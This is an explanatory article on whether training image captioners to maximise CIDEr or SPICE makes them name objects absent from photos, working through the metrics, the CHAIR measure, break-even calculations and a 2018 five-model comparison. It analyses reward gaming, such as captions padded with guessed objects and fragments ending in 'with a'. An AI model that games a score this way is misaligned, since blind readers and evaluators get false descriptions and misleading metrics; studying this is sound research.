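# Does training an image captioner to maximise CIDEr or SPICE make it name objects that are not in the picture?

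## How captioners are trained and scored, and how unsupported objects are counted

An image captioner is a model that writes a description of an image, usually in a single sentence. Captioners supply text for image search and for the screen readers that blind people use. Developers can train a captioner to copy human-written captions word by word, and then train it further to maximise a score, such as CIDEr or SPICE, that measures how closely its captions match the human ones. Several research groups have asked whether this further training makes captioners name more objects that are not in the image. Most papers call these objects "hallucinated", but "unsupported" is a plainer term.

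Unsupported objects matter most to readers who cannot check the picture. MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2016) interviewed six blind Twitter users for *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*. The users tended to believe wrong captions, even after a warning, and to fill in details that made the captions fit. Some would accept errors in return for more information, while one preferred to have less information that she could rely on.

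### The photographs, the captions and the labels

The standard test bed is COCO, short for Common Objects in Context. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, gathered 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes, largely by searching Flickr for pairs of objects, such as a dog and a car. The photographs contain 3.5 categories of object on average, and only one in ten contains a single category, so a captioner can learn which objects tend to appear together.

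Crowd workers labelled the objects using a list of 91 categories that a four-year-old would recognise. The 2014 release has outlines for 80 of them. Lin and colleagues left out the other eleven, including plate, desk, hat and window, because they were too numerous, ambiguous or rare, or because workers confused them with other categories. Eight workers looked at each photograph, and a category counted as present if any of them marked it, subject to later checks. The team estimated that this caught more than 99% of the categories present.

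Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, collected the captions separately from the object labels. They asked crowd workers to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words and to leave out unimportant details. Each image has five captions by different people, and researchers score a generated caption against these reference captions. The reference captions are less complete than the object labels by design, since a worker who followed the instructions would not mention, for example, a cup at the edge of a table.

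Chen and colleagues kept the references for the official test images private and set up a server to score submissions. For everyday comparisons, researchers use a different split of the data, which originated in Karpathy and Fei-Fei's *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions* (2014). That paper set aside 5,000 COCO images for tuning and another 5,000 for testing, and later users of the split train on the remaining 113,287. The 5,000 test images are known as the Karpathy test split, and *From Show to Tell* (2021), a survey of the field, reports that most of the literature uses it.

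### Cross-entropy training, and how a captioner writes

A captioner writes one word at a time. At each step, it uses the image and the words so far to assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary and to a marker that ends the sentence. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) used a vocabulary of about 10,000 words in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*.

Cross-entropy training pushes up the probability of each next word in a human caption. Write $w_1^*, \dots, w_T^*$ for the words of that caption, $I$ for the image and $\theta$ for the parameters of the model, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

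$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t^* \mid w_1^*, \dots, w_{t-1}^*, I).$$

The correct next word adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gives it 1%. All words count equally, so "on" and "bench" add the same amount when the model gives them the same probability. At every step, only the next word of the human caption counts as correct, although the other four people who described the picture chose other words.

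A trained model needs a rule for turning word probabilities into a sentence. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at each step and never revises it. Beam search keeps several partial sentences at each step. With a beam of five, it extends each of the five partial sentences by every possible next word, keeps the five most probable results, and repeats until the sentences end. It can therefore drop a first word that seemed probable but led only to improbable sentences.

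The decoding rule affects which captions a model produces. When Karpathy and Fei-Fei used a beam of seven, 60% of their model's captions already appeared in the training data. With a beam of one, which is greedy decoding, the share was 25%, and the CIDEr score fell from 0.66 to 0.61. A comparison between two training methods isolates the effect of training only if both captioners use the same decoding rule.

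### CIDEr

CIDEr and SPICE are overlap metrics, which score a caption by how closely it matches the reference captions. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed CIDEr, the older of the two, to measure how closely a caption resembles what most people would write about the picture. They explicitly distinguished this from what people like best.

CIDEr compares captions by their n-grams, sequences of $n$ consecutive words, with $n$ from one to four. It weights each n-gram in a caption by tf-idf (term frequency and inverse document frequency), the product of two factors. The first is the n-gram's share of all the n-grams in the caption. The second is its rarity across the dataset, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of all images to those whose references contain the n-gram. A word found in the references of one image in a hundred gets twice the rarity weight of a word found for one in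 ten, and a word like "a", which appears nearly everywhere, gets almost none. Object names are often rare in this sense, so they account for much of the score.

The weights for all n-grams of length $n$ form a vector, $g^n$. To compare a candidate caption $c$ with a reference $s_j$, CIDEr takes the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if the captions share no n-gram that carries weight. It averages the cosine over the $m$ references, and then over the four lengths:

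$$\text{CIDEr}(c,S) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}.$$

An n-gram that appears in no reference adds nothing to the numerator and increases the denominator, so it lowers the score. If the n-gram names an object, the reduction is the same whether the object is absent from the photograph or present but not mentioned in any reference.

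Vedantam and colleagues foresaw that people would optimise for their metric and get bad sentences with high scores. Their more robust variant, CIDEr-D, is the one that the COCO server uses:

$$\text{CIDEr-D}_n(c,S) = \frac{10}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{-\frac{(l(c)-l(s_j))^2}{2\sigma^2}}\; \frac{\min\left(g^n(c), g^n(s_j)\right)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}.$$

The minimum in the numerator does the clipping, so repeating a phrase more often than the reference does not raise the score. The exponential penalises differences in length, where $l$ is the number of words and $\sigma$ is 6. A candidate six words longer or shorter than a reference keeps 61% of its score against that reference, and one twelve words longer or shorter keeps 14%. Unlike the original CIDEr, CIDEr-D does not reduce words to their stems, so "dog" no longer matches "dogs". The final score is again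 the average over the four phrase lengths. The factor of 10 only changes the scale, and papers often multiply by another 100, so 1.063 appears as 106.3. In tables of COCO results, "CIDEr" commonly means CIDEr-D.

The highest possible score is 10, but when Chen and colleagues scored one extra human caption per test image against the other five, the humans got only 0.854, because people describe the same picture in different words. On the same server, with the same number of references, Rennie and colleagues combined four captioners trained on CIDEr-D and scored 1.123. The best earlier entry had scored 1.049. These systems' captions were closer to the average of what people write, which raises the score, so the results don't show that they described pictures better than people did. CIDEr is still used. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example,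 gives the 2014 formula for it.

### SPICE

Metrics built from n-grams can rate two captions as similar when they share a string of words but describe different scenes. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a caption about a young girl on a tennis court and another about a giraffe in a green field, which get a high similarity just because both contain "standing on top of a". The SPICE metric compares the content of captions instead of their wording.

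A parser first turns each caption into a scene graph, a structure that records the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. The program then reads the graph off as a list of tuples. "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" yields six:

- the objects (girl) and (court);
- the attributes (girl, young), (girl, standing) and (court, tennis);
- the relation (girl, on top of, court).

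SPICE merges the graphs of all the reference captions into one, combining synonyms, and converts that graph into its own list of tuples. Two tuples match if their words have the same dictionary form or are synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database. A tuple with one wrong element gets no credit.

Precision, $P$, is the share of the candidate's tuples that find a match. Recall, $R$, is the share of the references' tuples that do. SPICE is the F-score, the harmonic mean of the two:

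$$\text{SPICE} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose the references yield 20 tuples, and four of the candidate's six match. Precision is then 4/6, recall is 4/20, and SPICE is 0.31. Recall is low for nearly any single sentence, because one sentence cannot include everything five people mentioned. SPICE does not measure grammar, so it can be gamed.

Anderson and colleagues compared both metrics with human judgments of the entries to a 2015 captioning contest on COCO. SPICE had a correlation of 0.88 with the share of captions that judges found at least as good as a human's, against 0.43 for CIDEr. For ratings of correctness alone, the correlations were much closer, at 0.89 for SPICE and 0.81 for CIDEr. Captioners that scored higher on either metric therefore tended to be more accurate. The contest predates self-critical training, so these results do not settle whether the correlation holds when a captioner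 is trained to maximise the score itself.

The reason for doubt is that neither CIDEr nor SPICE uses the image. Anderson and colleagues say this explicitly and compare the task to scoring a machine translation. Both metrics compare a candidate caption with a set of reference captions, and CIDEr also uses word statistics from the dataset. Naming a bench raises the score if the references also name one and lowers it if they don't, whether or not there is a bench in the photograph.

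### Self-critical training

Researchers train on such a score for two reasons. The first is that during cross-entropy training, a captioner predicts each word from a human-written prefix, but in use it continues its own words, mistakes included, so an early error can spoil the rest of the sentence. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. The second is that the field ranks captioners by CIDEr and similar scores, which cross-entropy training does not directly optimise.

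Ordinary gradient training cannot maximise CIDEr directly, because it requires a score that changes smoothly with the captioner's parameters. CIDEr scores a finished string of words. A small change in the parameters usually leaves the string and its score unchanged, and when a word does change, the score jumps. The score is therefore not differentiable with respect to the parameters.

Reinforcement learning gets around this by working with the probabilities of whole captions, which do change smoothly. The method that Rennie and colleagues introduced, self-critical training, takes these steps for each training image:

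1. Sample a caption $w^s$ from the model, drawing every word at random according to its probability.
2. Produce the model's greedy caption $\hat{w}$ for the same image.
3. Score both against the reference captions, usually with CIDEr-D, and subtract: $r(w^s) - r(\hat{w})$.
4. If the difference is positive, adjust the parameters so that the sampled words become more probable. If it is negative, make them less probable. A larger difference means a larger adjustment.

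As a formula, the gradient of the loss is approximately

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta) \approx -\left(r(w^s) - r(\hat{w})\right)\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w^s),$$

and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Say the sampled caption scores 1.1 and the greedy one 0.8. The difference of 0.3 then multiplies the adjustment for every word in the sample. A word that had a probability of 0.2 gets an upward push in proportion to 0.3 × (1 − 0.2), or 0.24. A rival word at the same position with a probability of 0.5 gets a downward push of 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15.

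Subtracting the baseline makes training more stable. CIDEr-D is never negative, so without the subtraction, training would push up the probability of every sampled caption, good or bad, and only the size of the push would differ. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled caption leaves the average gradient unchanged and can greatly reduce its noise. Earlier methods trained a separate estimator to supply the baseline. This method uses the score of the model's own greedy caption, which is why it is called "self-critical".

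The reward applies to the whole caption, so a correct noun and an unsupported one in the same sample become more likely or less likely together. Training needs many samples to separate the words that raise the score by matching the reference captions from the words that happened to appear beside them.

Rennie and colleagues first trained each model with cross-entropy, then switched to self-critical training at a tenth of the initial learning rate. In a later version of the paper, they note that most sampled captions at first score well below the greedy one, so the early updates mostly make sampled captions less likely. On the Karpathy test split, with greedy decoding, self-critical training raised the CIDEr of their simplest captioner from 90.9 to 106.3. It raised the CIDEr of a stronger one, which weights different regions of the image as it writes each word, from 99.0 to 111.3. Beam search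 added about three points to the simple captioner's score before self-critical training and nothing after it.

The same experiments give reason to check what behaviour a reward encourages. Training on METEOR, another overlap metric, produced the best METEOR score but lowered CIDEr to 80.5, ten points below where it had started. When Rennie and colleagues left the end-of-sentence marker out of the CIDEr-D calculation, the model began to produce fragments ending in "with a" or "and a", despite the metric's clipping and length penalty. They fixed this by counting the marker as a word.

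### CHAIR: counting unsupported objects

A metric that uses information about the image has to come from elsewhere. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, built one from COCO's object labels and named it CHAIR, for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It comes in two versions, one per sentence and one per object:

$$\text{CHAIRs} = \frac{\text{captions with at least one unsupported object}}{\text{all captions}}, \qquad \text{CHAIRi} = \frac{\text{unsupported objects named}}{\text{all objects named}}.$$

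Lower is better for both. The program looks only for the 80 labelled categories, so it doesn't count a hat that the caption mentions but the picture lacks. It converts each word of the caption to the singular and looks it up in a list of synonyms, which maps "player" to "person", for example. It handles compounds separately, so "hot dog" does not count as a dog.

An object counts as present if the labels include it or any of the reference captions mentions it. Rohrbach and colleagues report that using either source alone gave rates that were wrong and too high. COCO has a label for "dining table", but people also write "table" for coffee tables and side tables, which have no label, so the reference captions are needed to count those. The labels are needed for objects that no annotator mentioned. In a simple model from Chen and colleagues, a person who sees an object mentions it with probability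 $p$ and the five annotators write independently, so the chance that all five leave it out is $(1-p)^5$. For an object that three people in ten would mention, that is 17%.

Take three captions of three different photographs. The bench caption is a real one from Rohrbach and colleagues, and the other two are hypothetical.

| Caption | Objects it names | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench | person, cell phone, bench | bench |
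| A cat asleep on a couch | cat, couch | none |
| A man at a table with a laptop and a cup | person, dining table, laptop, cup | laptop, cup |

Two of the three captions contain an unsupported object, so CHAIRs is 67%. Three of the nine named objects are unsupported, so CHAIRi is 33%. Removing the cup from the man's caption would leave CHAIRs at 67% but lower CHAIRi to 25% (two of eight). Removing the couch from the cat's caption instead would raise CHAIRi to 38% (three of eight), even though the unsupported objects would be the same.

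Neither version measures what a caption leaves out. Researchers measure this with coverage, also called object recall, which is the share of the objects in an image that the caption names. If the woman and her phone are the only labelled objects in the first photograph, the caption "a woman sitting down" has no unsupported object and a coverage of 50%.

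## One image, two captions: why an overlap score can pay for a guessed object

Rohrbach and colleagues open their paper with the photograph behind the bench caption in the table above. The captioner Neural Baby Talk, which builds its sentences around the output of an object detector, produced "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". Another captioner, TopDown, which weights different regions of the image as it generates a caption, produced "A woman is talking on a cell phone". The picture contains no bench, so TopDown's caption is the accurate one, yet it scores lower on both CIDEr and SPICE.

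| Caption | CIDEr | SPICE | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the bench | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Without the bench | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

The word "bench" can only have lowered the score, because CHAIR counts the bench as unsupported, which means no reference caption names it. The gain must have come from the words around it, perhaps "sitting", or "woman talking" where TopDown wrote "woman is talking". The caption would probably have scored even higher if it had ended at "sitting". An overlap metric can therefore rank a caption with an unsupported object above one without it, if enough of the other words match.

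A captioner writes without access to the reference captions. Over thousands of photographs, it will meet many in which a bench is likely but hard to make out, and in some of them the annotators did write "bench". Reward training adjusts the captioner according to its scores across all these cases. Naming an uncertain object therefore raises the average score if the probability that it matches the references is above a certain threshold, called the break-even probability. The calculations below find that threshold for invented captions with simple numbers. They illustrate how the formulas behave and are not measurements.

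### The break-even point for SPICE

Let $M$ be the number of matching tuples, $N_c$ the number in the candidate caption and $N_r$ the number in the merged references. Precision is $M/N_c$ and recall is $M/N_r$, so the F-score simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2M}{N_c + N_r}.$$

Now add $k$ tuples to the caption, and let $q$ be the share of them that match on average. The expected score becomes

$$\frac{2(M + qk)}{N_c + k + N_r},$$

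which is larger than $F$ exactly when

$$q > \frac{M}{N_c + N_r} = \frac{F}{2}.$$

Adding a guess raises the expected score if its probability of matching is more than half the current score. Take a caption with four tuples, three of which match, and references with 20 tuples. Its score is 6/24, or 0.25, so the break-even probability is 0.125. Adding "on a bench" contributes two tuples, one for the bench and one for the relation between the woman and the bench. Suppose both match with a probability of 0.3 and otherwise neither does. A hit gives 10/26, or 0.385, and a miss gives 6/26, or 0.231. The expected score is 0.277, about a tenth higher than before, even though the guess fails 70% of the time.

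If the bench is more likely to match than the relation, only the average of the two probabilities matters. With 0.3 for the object and 0.1 for the relation, the expected share that match is 0.2, and the guess still raises the expected score.

This rule is known from the theory of classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a classifier whose probabilities are accurate gets its best F-score by accepting every item whose probability exceeds half of that best score. They also describe an odd special case in which a classifier with no information should accept everything. If one item in ten is positive, accepting every item gives a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1, so the F-score is 0.18. Each item has a 0.1 probability of being positive, which is above the threshold of 0.09.

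Guessing an object can easily raise a caption's score because captions have such low recall. González-Chávez, Ruiz and colleagues (2022), in *Are metrics measuring what they should?*, put the best SPICE scores of the time at around 0.25. At that level, adding an uncertain object raises the expected score if it has more than about a one-in-eight chance of matching the reference captions, and the threshold is lower for a weaker caption.

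### The break-even point for CIDEr

CIDEr combines four lengths of word sequence, but this example uses only single words for simplicity. If the candidate's vector has a squared length (the sum of its squared weights) of 10 and its dot product with the reference is 5, the score is proportional to 5/√10, or 1.58. Adding a noun with a squared weight of 4 raises the candidate's squared length to 14, while the length of the reference vector is held fixed. If the reference contains the noun with the same weight, the dot product rises to 9 and the score to 9/√14, or 2.41. If it does not, the score falls to 5/√14, or 1.34.

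A hit therefore raises the score by 52% and a miss lowers it by 15%. The two balance when

$$5 + 4p = 5\sqrt{1.4}, \qquad p \approx 0.23.$$

For a noun with a very small weight, the break-even probability would be 0.25. If the two vectors are equally long, the cosine in this example is 0.5, so the break-even probability is again about half the current score. A rarer noun carries more weight, which lowers the break-even probability slightly, to 0.19 for a squared weight of 16.

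Longer sequences can work for or against a guess. Ending a caption with "bench" also adds "a bench", "on a bench" and "sitting on a bench". These match less often than the noun alone because people phrase things differently, and if the noun is wrong, none of them match. But captions share few long sequences with any reference, and a low current similarity means a low break-even point. If a caption has no four-word sequence in common with a reference, a wrong guess doesn't lower the score at that length, and any match raises it. The words before the noun can also match when the noun doesn't, as they seem to have done in the bench caption.

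The length penalty in CIDEr-D matters more. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) reports that human captions on COCO average 10.4 words and that conventional captioners write between 9 and 10. If every reference is 10.4 words long, lengthening a caption from 8 words to 12, as in the two captions of the woman, brings it slightly closer to the reference length and lowers the break-even point in the single-word example from 0.23 to 0.16. Lengthening it from 10 words to 14 moves it further from the reference length and raises the break-even point to 0.52, unless the extra words also match the references. Replacing a vague noun with a specific one does not change the length. CIDEr-D therefore encourages guessing when the caption is short or needs a noun anyway, but gives much less incentive to add further objects.

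### A match is a mention

Both calculations depend on the chance that an object matches a reference caption. This is lower than the chance that the object is in the photograph, because an annotator must also have mentioned it. For SPICE, one mention among five captions is enough. For CIDEr, an object that only one of five annotators mentions raises the score against that annotator's caption and lowers it against the other four.

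The table applies Chen and colleagues' model of independent annotators to the two invented captions above, without a length penalty. It shows how likely an object must be to appear in the picture before it is worth naming.

| Share of people who mention the object when it is there | Needed for SPICE | Needed for CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13% | 25% |
| 40% | 14% | 57% |
| 20% | 19% | never worth naming |

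The last row describes a small object, such as a cup at the edge of a table. On average, naming the cup raises the SPICE score if there is a one-in-five chance that it exists, but lowers the CIDEr score even if the cup is in plain view. CIDEr can therefore discourage true statements as well as false ones, and it rewards guesses only about objects that most people would mention if they were there.

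Rewarding precision alone creates a very different incentive. One measure of precision is 1 − CHAIRi, the share of named objects that are supported, which some work on large vision-language models has since made part of the reward. If $s$ of $n$ named objects are supported, adding another that is present with probability $q$ changes the expected score from $s/n$ to $(s+q)/(n+1)$. This is an improvement only if $q$ exceeds $s/n$, the current precision. When nine in ten named objects are supported, the next one must be more than 90% likely to be present to raise the expected score.

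A caption that names one obvious object gets full marks for precision, but people who judge captions want more than that. *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (2021) rates precision and recall separately, treats them as a trade-off, and finds that machine captions fall short of human ones especially in recall. A fuller description therefore requires some willingness to name uncertain objects, but the low break-even points of the overlap metrics don't reflect how much a wrong object would matter to the reader. Most language-model tests are at the opposite extreme from precision. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that these tests penalise a wrong answer no more than "I don't know", so the break-even probability is zero.

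### Captioners also guess without a reward

Cross-entropy training also leads to guessed objects, because it teaches the captioner which words usually follow others, so none of this shows that training on CIDEr or SPICE produces more unsupported objects. Suppose that after "sitting on a" the captioner gives "bench" a probability of 0.4 and "chair" and "couch" 0.3 each. Greedy decoding writes "bench", and if those probabilities are accurate, the human caption will have a different word six times in ten. The captioner can't leave the seat out at that point, because "sitting on a" needs a noun to complete it.

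Unsupported objects tend to follow familiar wording. Rohrbach and colleagues found that they appear on average at the sixth word, in sentences of about nine words. They also found that "sitting" or "top" often comes before a mention of a dining table that isn't there, and "kitchen" before an absent sink. The dining table was the most frequent unsupported object for nearly every captioner they tested, regardless of training method. People commonly mention these objects, so CIDEr's incentive could explain the pattern, but learned habits of wording could explain it equally well.

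The reward also discourages bad guesses. In the single-word example, a miss lowers the score by 15%, so self-critical training tends to make such a caption less likely. If a captioner's doubtful nouns match one time in ten, it is below the break-even point for CIDEr, and training should teach it to name fewer of them. A captioner whose doubtful nouns match one time in three can raise its score by naming more. Whether training increases or reduces guessing therefore depends on how the captioner behaved beforehand and on whether it can tell a likely object from an unlikely one. Finding out which effect is larger requires comparing the same captioners under both kinds of training.

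### What happens to the scores when absent objects go

To remove the unsupported objects, Rohrbach and colleagues modified TopDown so that any word for a labelled object absent from the image had a very low probability. They called the result TD-Restrict. Both versions used greedy decoding, so their captions are identical up to the first unsupported word. The paper prints two pairs of captions, with the scores multiplied by 100.

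| Captioner | Caption | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopDown | A cat is sitting on a bed in a room | 69.7 | 12.1 |
| TD-Restrict | A bed with a blanket and a pillow on it | 52.5 | 23.5 |
| TopDown | A cat laying on the ground with a frisbee | 37.0 | 8.0 |
| TD-Restrict | A black and white animal laying on the ground | 17.4 | 7.7 |

Neither photograph contains a cat. Removing the cat from the caption lowered CIDEr by a quarter in the first pair and by more than half in the second. SPICE nearly doubled in the first pair and hardly moved in the second. These two examples were hand-picked, so they can't show how often the scores move this way.

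The intervention also changes more than the object. In the second pair, the restricted caption lost the frisbee, which was in the image, and Rohrbach and colleagues attribute the lower scores to that loss. Across their captions, the words after the unsupported object differed between the two versions 47.3% of the time. Sometimes one unsupported object led to another, as when a false cat led to a false chair, or a false dog to a false frisbee. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a whole continuation on the score, as self-critical training does, and doesn't isolate the effect of the cat.

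A broader test in the same paper correlates the score of each caption with the absence of unsupported objects.

| Captioner | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| FC, which receives the image only at the start | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Att2In, which weights image regions | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| TopDown | 0.19 | 0.22 |

All six correlations are positive, so captions without unsupported objects score higher on average, but the correlations are weak. Squaring them gives the share of variation in the scores that is associated with whether a caption has an unsupported object, which is 3% to 7% for CIDEr and 5% to 10% for SPICE. The correlations are low partly because a rare yes-or-no outcome cannot correlate perfectly with a continuous score. But if one caption in ten has an unsupported object and the scores follow a bell curve, the highest possible correlation is just under 0.6, well above the measured values.

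Captions with similar SPICE scores can also differ in how often they name unsupported objects, depending on the captioner. Among captions with a SPICE score between 0.10 and 0.20, TopDown's contained unsupported objects less often than FC's.

People care about what CIDEr and SPICE leave out. Rohrbach and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate captions from five captioners for 500 images. Adding 1 − CHAIRi to each score slightly raised its correlation with the ratings, from 0.28 to 0.32 for CIDEr and from 0.25 to 0.28 for SPICE.

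### Evidence that the scores do track correctness

Anderson and colleagues found that both CIDEr and SPICE correlated strongly with human ratings of correctness in the 2015 contest, which would be hard to explain if overlap metrics mainly rewarded invented objects. But that result compares averages for whole systems, and a captioner that recognises objects well will tend to do well on both the metrics and the human ratings. Self-critical training scores single captions, for which the agreement is weaker. On Flickr 8K, a smaller set of captioned photographs, the rank correlation with human quality ratings was 0.44 for CIDEr and 0.45 for SPICE, compared with a correlation of 0.73 between human raters.

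The contest judges also rated how detailed the captions were. These ratings had a correlation of −0.21 with CIDEr, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few systems, and 0.46 with SPICE, which is suggestive at best. The difference is consistent with the table of break-even points, where SPICE gives credit for minor objects and CIDEr does not.

A more direct test of a metric is to plant an error in a correct caption and see whether the score drops. González-Chávez and colleagues did this crudely by replacing a quarter or half of the words in human captions with random ones. CIDEr separated the damaged captions from the intact ones better than SPICE did. But random words mostly produce nonsense, whereas an object named in a caption but missing from the picture is usually plausible.

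In *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017) built a subtler test from COCO. They replaced one noun in a human caption with another from the same broad category, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". The new object had to be missing from the image's labels, and the original noun had to appear in more than one of the image's captions. For each image, they kept the false caption to which an existing captioner assigned the highest probability.

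In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) used 32,000 of these pairs to measure how often each metric gave the true caption the higher score. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Metric | One reference | Four references |
|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 82.5% | 90.6% |
| SPICE | 75.5% | 86.1% |
| CLIPScore, which uses the image and no references | 87.2% | 87.2% |

With four references, CIDEr came close to the 92% that Shekhar and colleagues measured for people, though people had the harder task of judging one caption at a time. Newer metrics do better. Sarto and colleagues list 85.7% for CIDEr, 75.5% for SPICE and 97.3% for RefFLEUR, in which a multimodal language model grades the caption using both the image and the references.

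Much of the overlap metrics' success comes from how the test works. *Mutual Information Divergence* (2022) reports that the original noun appears in about 67% of single references and 87% of sets of four. A program that looked for the noun in the references, and guessed at random when it wasn't there, would be right about 83% of the time with one reference and 93% with four. CIDEr's results are close to both figures. Hessel and colleagues agree with Rohrbach and colleagues that the traditional metrics cannot always predict unsupported objects, particularly when there are few references.

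The test also replaces a noun that several annotators used, whereas a captioner that guesses will often add an object to an otherwise correct caption. Replacing a correct noun with a wrong one lowers the score far more than adding a wrong one. In the invented CIDEr example, replacing a matching noun, whose squared weight is 4, with a wrong one of equal weight cuts the dot product from 5 to 1 and the score by 80%, while adding the wrong noun lowers the score by 15%. In the SPICE example, replacing one object lowers the score by a third, from 0.25 to 0.17, while adding a wrong one lowers it by 4%, to 0.24.

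## Five captioners trained both ways: the 2018 comparison

The question of whether training on CIDEr adds or removes unsupported objects goes back to an experiment in the paper that introduced CHAIR. Rohrbach and colleagues compared cross-entropy and self-critical versions of five captioners by counting the unsupported objects in their captions for the Karpathy test split. They generated all the captions using beam search with a beam size of five.

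### What each captioner receives

All five captioners use image features from ResNet-101, an image-recognition network with 101 layers, and write with an LSTM, a network that carries information from one word to the next. They differ mainly in how much information from the photograph reaches the LSTM.

- FC averages the features over the whole photograph and receives the result once, before the first word.
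- LRCN also works from an averaged summary, but receives it again at every word.
- Att2In keeps a grid of locations, 14 by 14 in the original design, and weights them afresh for each word.
- TopDown weights a grid too, with one LSTM layer to set the weights and another to choose the words.
- TopDown-BB replaces the grid with regions that an object detector has picked out.

Both TopDown designs come from Anderson, He and colleagues (2017), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*. They trained the detector on 1,600 object classes from Visual Genome, a densely labelled collection of photographs. The captioner gets the visual features of each region but not the detector's label for it.

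The first four captioners run on the same open-source code, which Rohrbach and colleagues credit to *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions* (Luo, Price and colleagues, 2018). TopDown-BB runs on code by its designers, Anderson, He and colleagues, who also did the reward training differently. They sampled captions only from the five that beam search had kept, which let them finish in a single pass through the training data. Comparing TopDown with TopDown-BB therefore mixes the effect of the regions with that of the training procedure.

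Self-critical training starts from a cross-entropy model, so the self-critical version has usually had more training. In their own experiments, Luo and colleagues trained models for 40 passes with cross-entropy and then 20 more with the reward. They gave the models without a reward the same 20 extra passes. Rohrbach and colleagues do not report how many passes each model had, so extra training could account for part of the differences they found.

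### The scores under both kinds of training

Each cell gives the cross-entropy result first and the self-critical result second. The CHAIR figures are percentages.

| Captioner | CIDEr | SPICE | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 → 93.0 | 17.0 → 16.9 | 17.7 → 17.7 | 12.6 → 12.9 |
| FC | 95.8 → 103.9 | 17.9 → 18.4 | 15.4 → 14.4 | 11.0 → 10.1 |
| Att2In | 102.0 → 106.7 | 18.9 → 19.0 | 10.8 → 12.2 | 7.9 → 8.4 |
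| TopDown | 107.6 → 117.2 | 19.9 → 20.4 | 8.4 → 13.6 | 6.1 → 8.8 |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 → 120.6 | 20.4 → 21.4 | 8.3 → 10.4 | 5.9 → 6.9 |

CIDEr rose for all five captioners under self-critical training. CHAIRs rose for the three that weight locations or regions, did not change for LRCN, and fell for FC. Rohrbach and colleagues write in their results that self-critical training "frequently" increases unsupported objects, which fits the table, but they omit "frequently" in their discussion.

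Among the cross-entropy versions of the five captioners, a higher CIDEr always goes with a lower CHAIRs, meaning that fewer captions name an absent object. This pattern does not always hold when self-critical versions are compared with cross-entropy ones. The self-critical TopDown has a higher CIDEr than the cross-entropy TopDown-BB (117.2 against 113.7), but 13.6% of its captions name an absent object, compared with 8.3%.

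### How much of this could be chance

A different set of 5,000 photographs would have given slightly different figures. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two CHAIRs values written as fractions, and the two sets of captions count as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{5000}}.$$

With both rates near 10%, the standard error of the difference between them is 0.6 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a difference of more than about two standard errors only one time in twenty.

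| Captioner | Change in CHAIRs | Standard error | Change ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 0.0 | 0.76 | 0.0 |
| FC | −1.0 | 0.71 | −1.4 |
| Att2In | +1.4 | 0.64 | +2.2 |
| TopDown | +5.2 | 0.62 | +8.3 |
| TopDown-BB | +2.1 | 0.58 | +3.6 |

The rises for TopDown and TopDown-BB are well outside sampling error. The rise for Att2In is only just outside it, and one result of that size among five comparisons is weak evidence. The fall for FC is within sampling error.

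Both versions described the same photographs, so the captions are not independent. A paired test would use only the photographs on which exactly one version named an unsupported object. FC had about 770 affected captions before and 720 after. If more than roughly 420 photographs were affected both times, the fall would be statistically significant. That much overlap is plausible, since a photograph that leads to an error in one version tends to do so in the other, but the overlap cannot be calculated from the published totals.

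The table has one training run per cell, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between runs. Rennie and colleagues trained four self-critical models, using a close relative of Att2In, from different random starting points. They got a CIDEr of 113.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so CIDEr varied little with the starting point. Rohrbach and colleagues don't report how much CHAIR varies between runs.

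Changes in the training set-up clearly matter. For a later experiment in the same paper, Rohrbach and colleagues used another version of TopDown, which had a CHAIRs of 10.8 and a CIDEr of 103.4, compared with 8.4 and 107.6 in the main table. A gap of four CIDEr points is too large to come from the random start, so the settings probably differed. If they had used that version as the baseline in the main table, the largest rise in CHAIRs of the five would have been 2.8 points instead of 5.2. FC varied even more, with a CHAIRs of 23.6 in the later experiment and 15.4 in the main table.

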